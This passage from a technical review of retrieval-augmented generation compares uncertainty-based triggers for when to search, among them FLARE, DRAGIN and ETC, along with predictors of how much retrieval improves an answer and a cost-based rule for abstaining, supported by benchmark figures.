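The difference *D* can't identify the 200 questions where both runs are wrong. *D* is about 0.3 when the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.67, and also when they are 0.20 and 0.15. To decide whether to answer at all, the operator needs an estimate of *p*, the chance that the chosen answer is right, and can also get this from the labelled questions.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and abstaining is worth nothing. Answering is then worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when

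*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If one wrong answer does as much damage as four right answers do good, *c* is 4 and the system should answer only when *p* is above 0.8. Combining this test with the cut-off on *D* gives a complete rule:

| Runs | *D* | *p* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| same answer | any | high enough | give the answer |
| different answers | above the cut-off | high enough | keep the RAG answer |
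| different answers | below the cut-off | high enough | fall back to the no-retrieval answer |
| any | any | too low | search again with a new query, then abstain if *p* is still too low |

An operator who must cite a document for every answer can't fall back to the no-retrieval answer, because it has no source. The operator can instead use the RAG answer, search again or abstain.

Each additional search is another chance to retrieve a false passage that makes the model confident. If 10% of searches retrieve such a passage, the chance of retrieving at least one in three searches is 27%. It is therefore safer to limit the number of searches and to estimate *p* on labelled questions that went through the same number of searches.

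### Deciding before retrieval

Running both prompts requires a search and an extra generation for every question. A system can avoid some of this work by running the model without passages first and searching only if the model is uncertain. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) does this, measuring uncertainty by the normalised negative log-probability of the no-retrieval answer. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, raising the uncertainty threshold led the model to answer more questions without retrieval, but the accuracy of those answers fell steadily.

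*Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) scores only the first few tokens of a draft, using either token entropy or the gap between the two highest logits. It converts the gap to an uncertainty of exp(−gap/*β*). In the stadium example, "Old" has a probability of 0.70 and "Wembley" 0.20, so the gap is ln 3.5, or 1.25. With *β* set to 1, the uncertainty is 0.29, the ratio of the smaller probability to the larger.

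A score like this can indicate that the model lacks an answer, but not whether the collection has one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes retrieval as useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds through irrelevant or conflicting text. Nobody knows before the search how much uncertainty the retrieved text will add. The design also never corrects a confident mistake, because a confident answer of Wembley doesn't trigger a search.

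In the medical results, retrieval raised accuracy on MedXpertQA from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the model's confidence was barely better than chance at identifying right answers, with an AUROC of 0.506. On MMLU-Pro the AUROC was 0.891, but always retrieving lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 79.4%. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* treats it as a paradox that confidence worked best where there was least to gain. Three question sets are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible, since a model that knows little about a subject may also be poor at judging which of its answers are right.

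### Triggers during generation

A long answer may need several facts, so some systems decide more than once, as they write, whether to search. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested an early example, FLARE, on the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003. FLARE drafts the next sentence without retrieved passages and keeps it if every token has a probability of at least *θ*. Otherwise it uses the draft to build a search query, retrieves passages and writes the sentence again. Raising *θ* from 0 to 1 takes the system from never searching to searching for every sentence.

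An error in the draft can make the search return the wrong pages. If the model writes in its draft that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the search may return pages about that university instead of the University of Delaware, where he studied. FLARE therefore removes low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need two facts from different articles, removing the words raised exact-match accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%. Accuracy was 39.4% with a single search at the start and 28.2% with no retrieval.

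More searching did not always help. On StrategyQA, FLARE's accuracy dropped once it ran searches for more than half of the sentences it generated. Accuracy was 72.9% with no retrieval, 68.6% with a single search at the start, and 77.3% with FLARE.

FLARE treats every uncertain token alike, including words that carry no facts. DRAGIN, by Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), instead scores each token by

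*Hᵢ* × *aᵢ* × *sᵢ*

and searches when the score exceeds a threshold. Here *Hᵢ* is the token's entropy, *aᵢ* is the highest attention that any later token pays to it, and *sᵢ* is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. If "Old" has an entropy of 0.80 and "Trafford" gives it an attention weight of 0.6, its score is 0.48. The system cuts the text off at the token that triggered the search, builds a query from the words that token attended to most, and continues with the new passages. This requires an open model.

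With LLaMA-2-13B-chat, DRAGIN scored 30.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 24.5% for a single search and 22.4% for FLARE. FLARE's earlier advantage over a single search evidently did not carry over to this model. On IIRC, a reading-comprehension set, DRAGIN did slightly worse than a single search, scoring 18.5% compared with 19.6%. Changing DRAGIN's threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 had little effect on HotpotQA, where accuracy stayed between 29.3% and 30.4%.

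Both methods wait until the model is already uncertain, by which time it may have written something false. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, try to act sooner by tracking how entropy changes. Their method, ETC, computes the second difference over three successive tokens, after removing common words:

*Hᵢ*₊₂ − 2*Hᵢ*₊₁ + *Hᵢ*

ETC compares each change in entropy with the change before it. If entropy goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.9, it rises by 0.1 and then by 0.6, and the difference of 0.5 signals a sudden rise. ETC averages this difference with the previous one, giving less weight to whichever is further from the running mean, and searches if the result is large enough in either direction. A steady climb from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 gives a difference of zero, even though the model is becoming less certain. A sudden fall, such as 0.9,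 0.9, 0.2, gives −0.7 and can trigger a search just as the model becomes confident.

For each of three models, ETC's average score over four datasets was 6% to 12% higher, in relative terms, than the best other method's. ETC averaged 1.29 searches per question, compared with 3.31 for DRAGIN. Three experts examined 100 cases and judged that 22% of ETC's searches came after an error had appeared, compared with 33% for DRAGIN.

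Li and colleagues also judged 79% of ETC's searches and 95% of DRAGIN's to be redundant. They define a search as redundant if the model could have answered correctly without it, but such high rates are hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy of about 15% to 17% without retrieval on the same dataset. Elsewhere they count a search as redundant if it did not improve the answer, which would include questions the model got wrong both with and without retrieval. Even by that definition, about four in five of ETC's searches did not help. None of these triggers compares the answers before and after a search, so they cannot detect when a search makes the answer worse.

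### Plain scores against elaborate methods

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 27 uncertainty scores with eight adaptive methods, including FLARE and DRAGIN. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each uncertainty score, they trained a small classifier on labelled answers to decide when to retrieve. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer. The last two columns give the average number of calls to the language model per question.

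| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Mean token entropy | DRAGIN | Calls, entropy | Calls, DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 48.0% | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 29.8% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.8% | 45.6% | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
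| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 13.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that plain scores beat the elaborate methods on simple questions, match them on multi-step ones, and need far less computation. The savings are clear, especially against Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages and models and made as many as 80 calls per question. But on the multi-step dataset 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN beat mean token entropy by almost eight points, so "match" is too generous there.

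Most of the entropy results are also close to those of always retrieving. On the five datasets other than TriviaQA, the system retrieved for 88% to 100% of questions and gained at most 0.4 points over always retrieving, well within the sampling error of one to two points. It made nearly two model calls per question, while always retrieving takes one. It retrieved rarely only on TriviaQA (30% of questions), where it beat always retrieving by four points but never retrieving by only 1.4. The classifier seems mainly to have learned whether always or never retrieving suited each dataset better.

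DRAGIN's advantage on multi-step questions probably comes more from searching repeatedly than from detecting when a search is needed. Its AUROC for identifying questions that the model could answer without retrieval was 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for mean token entropy. It searched nearly three times per question on 2WikiMultihopQA, which gave it a chance to look up each fact separately.

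When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. But the systems tended to retrieve more often on the new dataset, and became noticeably worse at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval. Accuracy may have held up partly because retrieving too often does little harm on datasets where always retrieving works well.

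### Predicting the gain from retrieval

Two studies from 2026 try to predict the gain from retrieval directly. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) define this gain as the F1 of the RAG answer minus that of the no-retrieval answer. They tested Llama-3-8B with three retrievers on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and measured rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions.

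The perplexity of the RAG answer had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.30 with the answer's quality but only 0.14 to 0.15 with the gain from retrieval. This is as expected, because a confident, correct RAG answer brings no gain if the model would have been right without retrieval. Features of the search results, such as the top passage's retrieval score and how similar the passages were to one another, together had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.22 with the gain. Adding answer perplexity raised this to between 0.23 and 0.25. Adding how predictable the passages were to the model helped mainly with the weakest retriever, and adding readability helped little. With every feature included, the correlation was no higher than 0.26. Tian and colleagues didn't include the confidence of the no-retrieval run, so their result doesn't measure how well comparing the two runs would predict the gain.

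Dado and colleagues did compare the runs. The table compares the predictors they tested, including their entropy difference and one that reads both answers. The correlations use the numerical size of the gain, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Tian and colleagues.

| Information used | Trained on known answers | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question words and collection statistics | no | about 0 to 0.1 |
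| Fall in the highest token entropy between runs | no | −0.04 to 0.56 |
| Question and passages | yes | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Hidden states of the model before it answers | yes | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and no-retrieval answer | yes | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| Question, passages and both answers | yes | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The generated answers are much better for predicting the gain than the wording of the question, which is almost useless. The hidden-state predictor is a compromise for operators when generating two full answers isn't practical. It processes both prompts once and estimates how good each answer would be, which cuts the number of generated tokens by 82% to 95%. The predictor improved further when it also used the first few tokens of each answer, though tokens beyond about the eighth added little.

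Dado and colleagues then used the trained predictors to choose between runs, keeping the RAG answer whenever the predicted gain was above zero. Zero is a natural cut-off because the predictor estimates the gain itself, which a raw difference in entropy does not. The predictor that reads both answers typically closed about half the gap between always retrieving and always choosing the better answer.

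Much of that success depended on how quality was measured. Dado and colleagues had tested each predictor on an automatic measure it was trained on. For Falcon-3-10B-Instruct with keyword-based retrieval, the predictor that reads both answers closed 22% to 79% of the gap on those measures. When GPT-4o judged the chosen answers instead, the range was −19% to 27%, and in two of the nine cases the predictor did worse than always retrieving. The hidden-state predictor, which was trained on all three measures at once, did better under GPT-4o's judgement, closing 5% to 32% of the gap.
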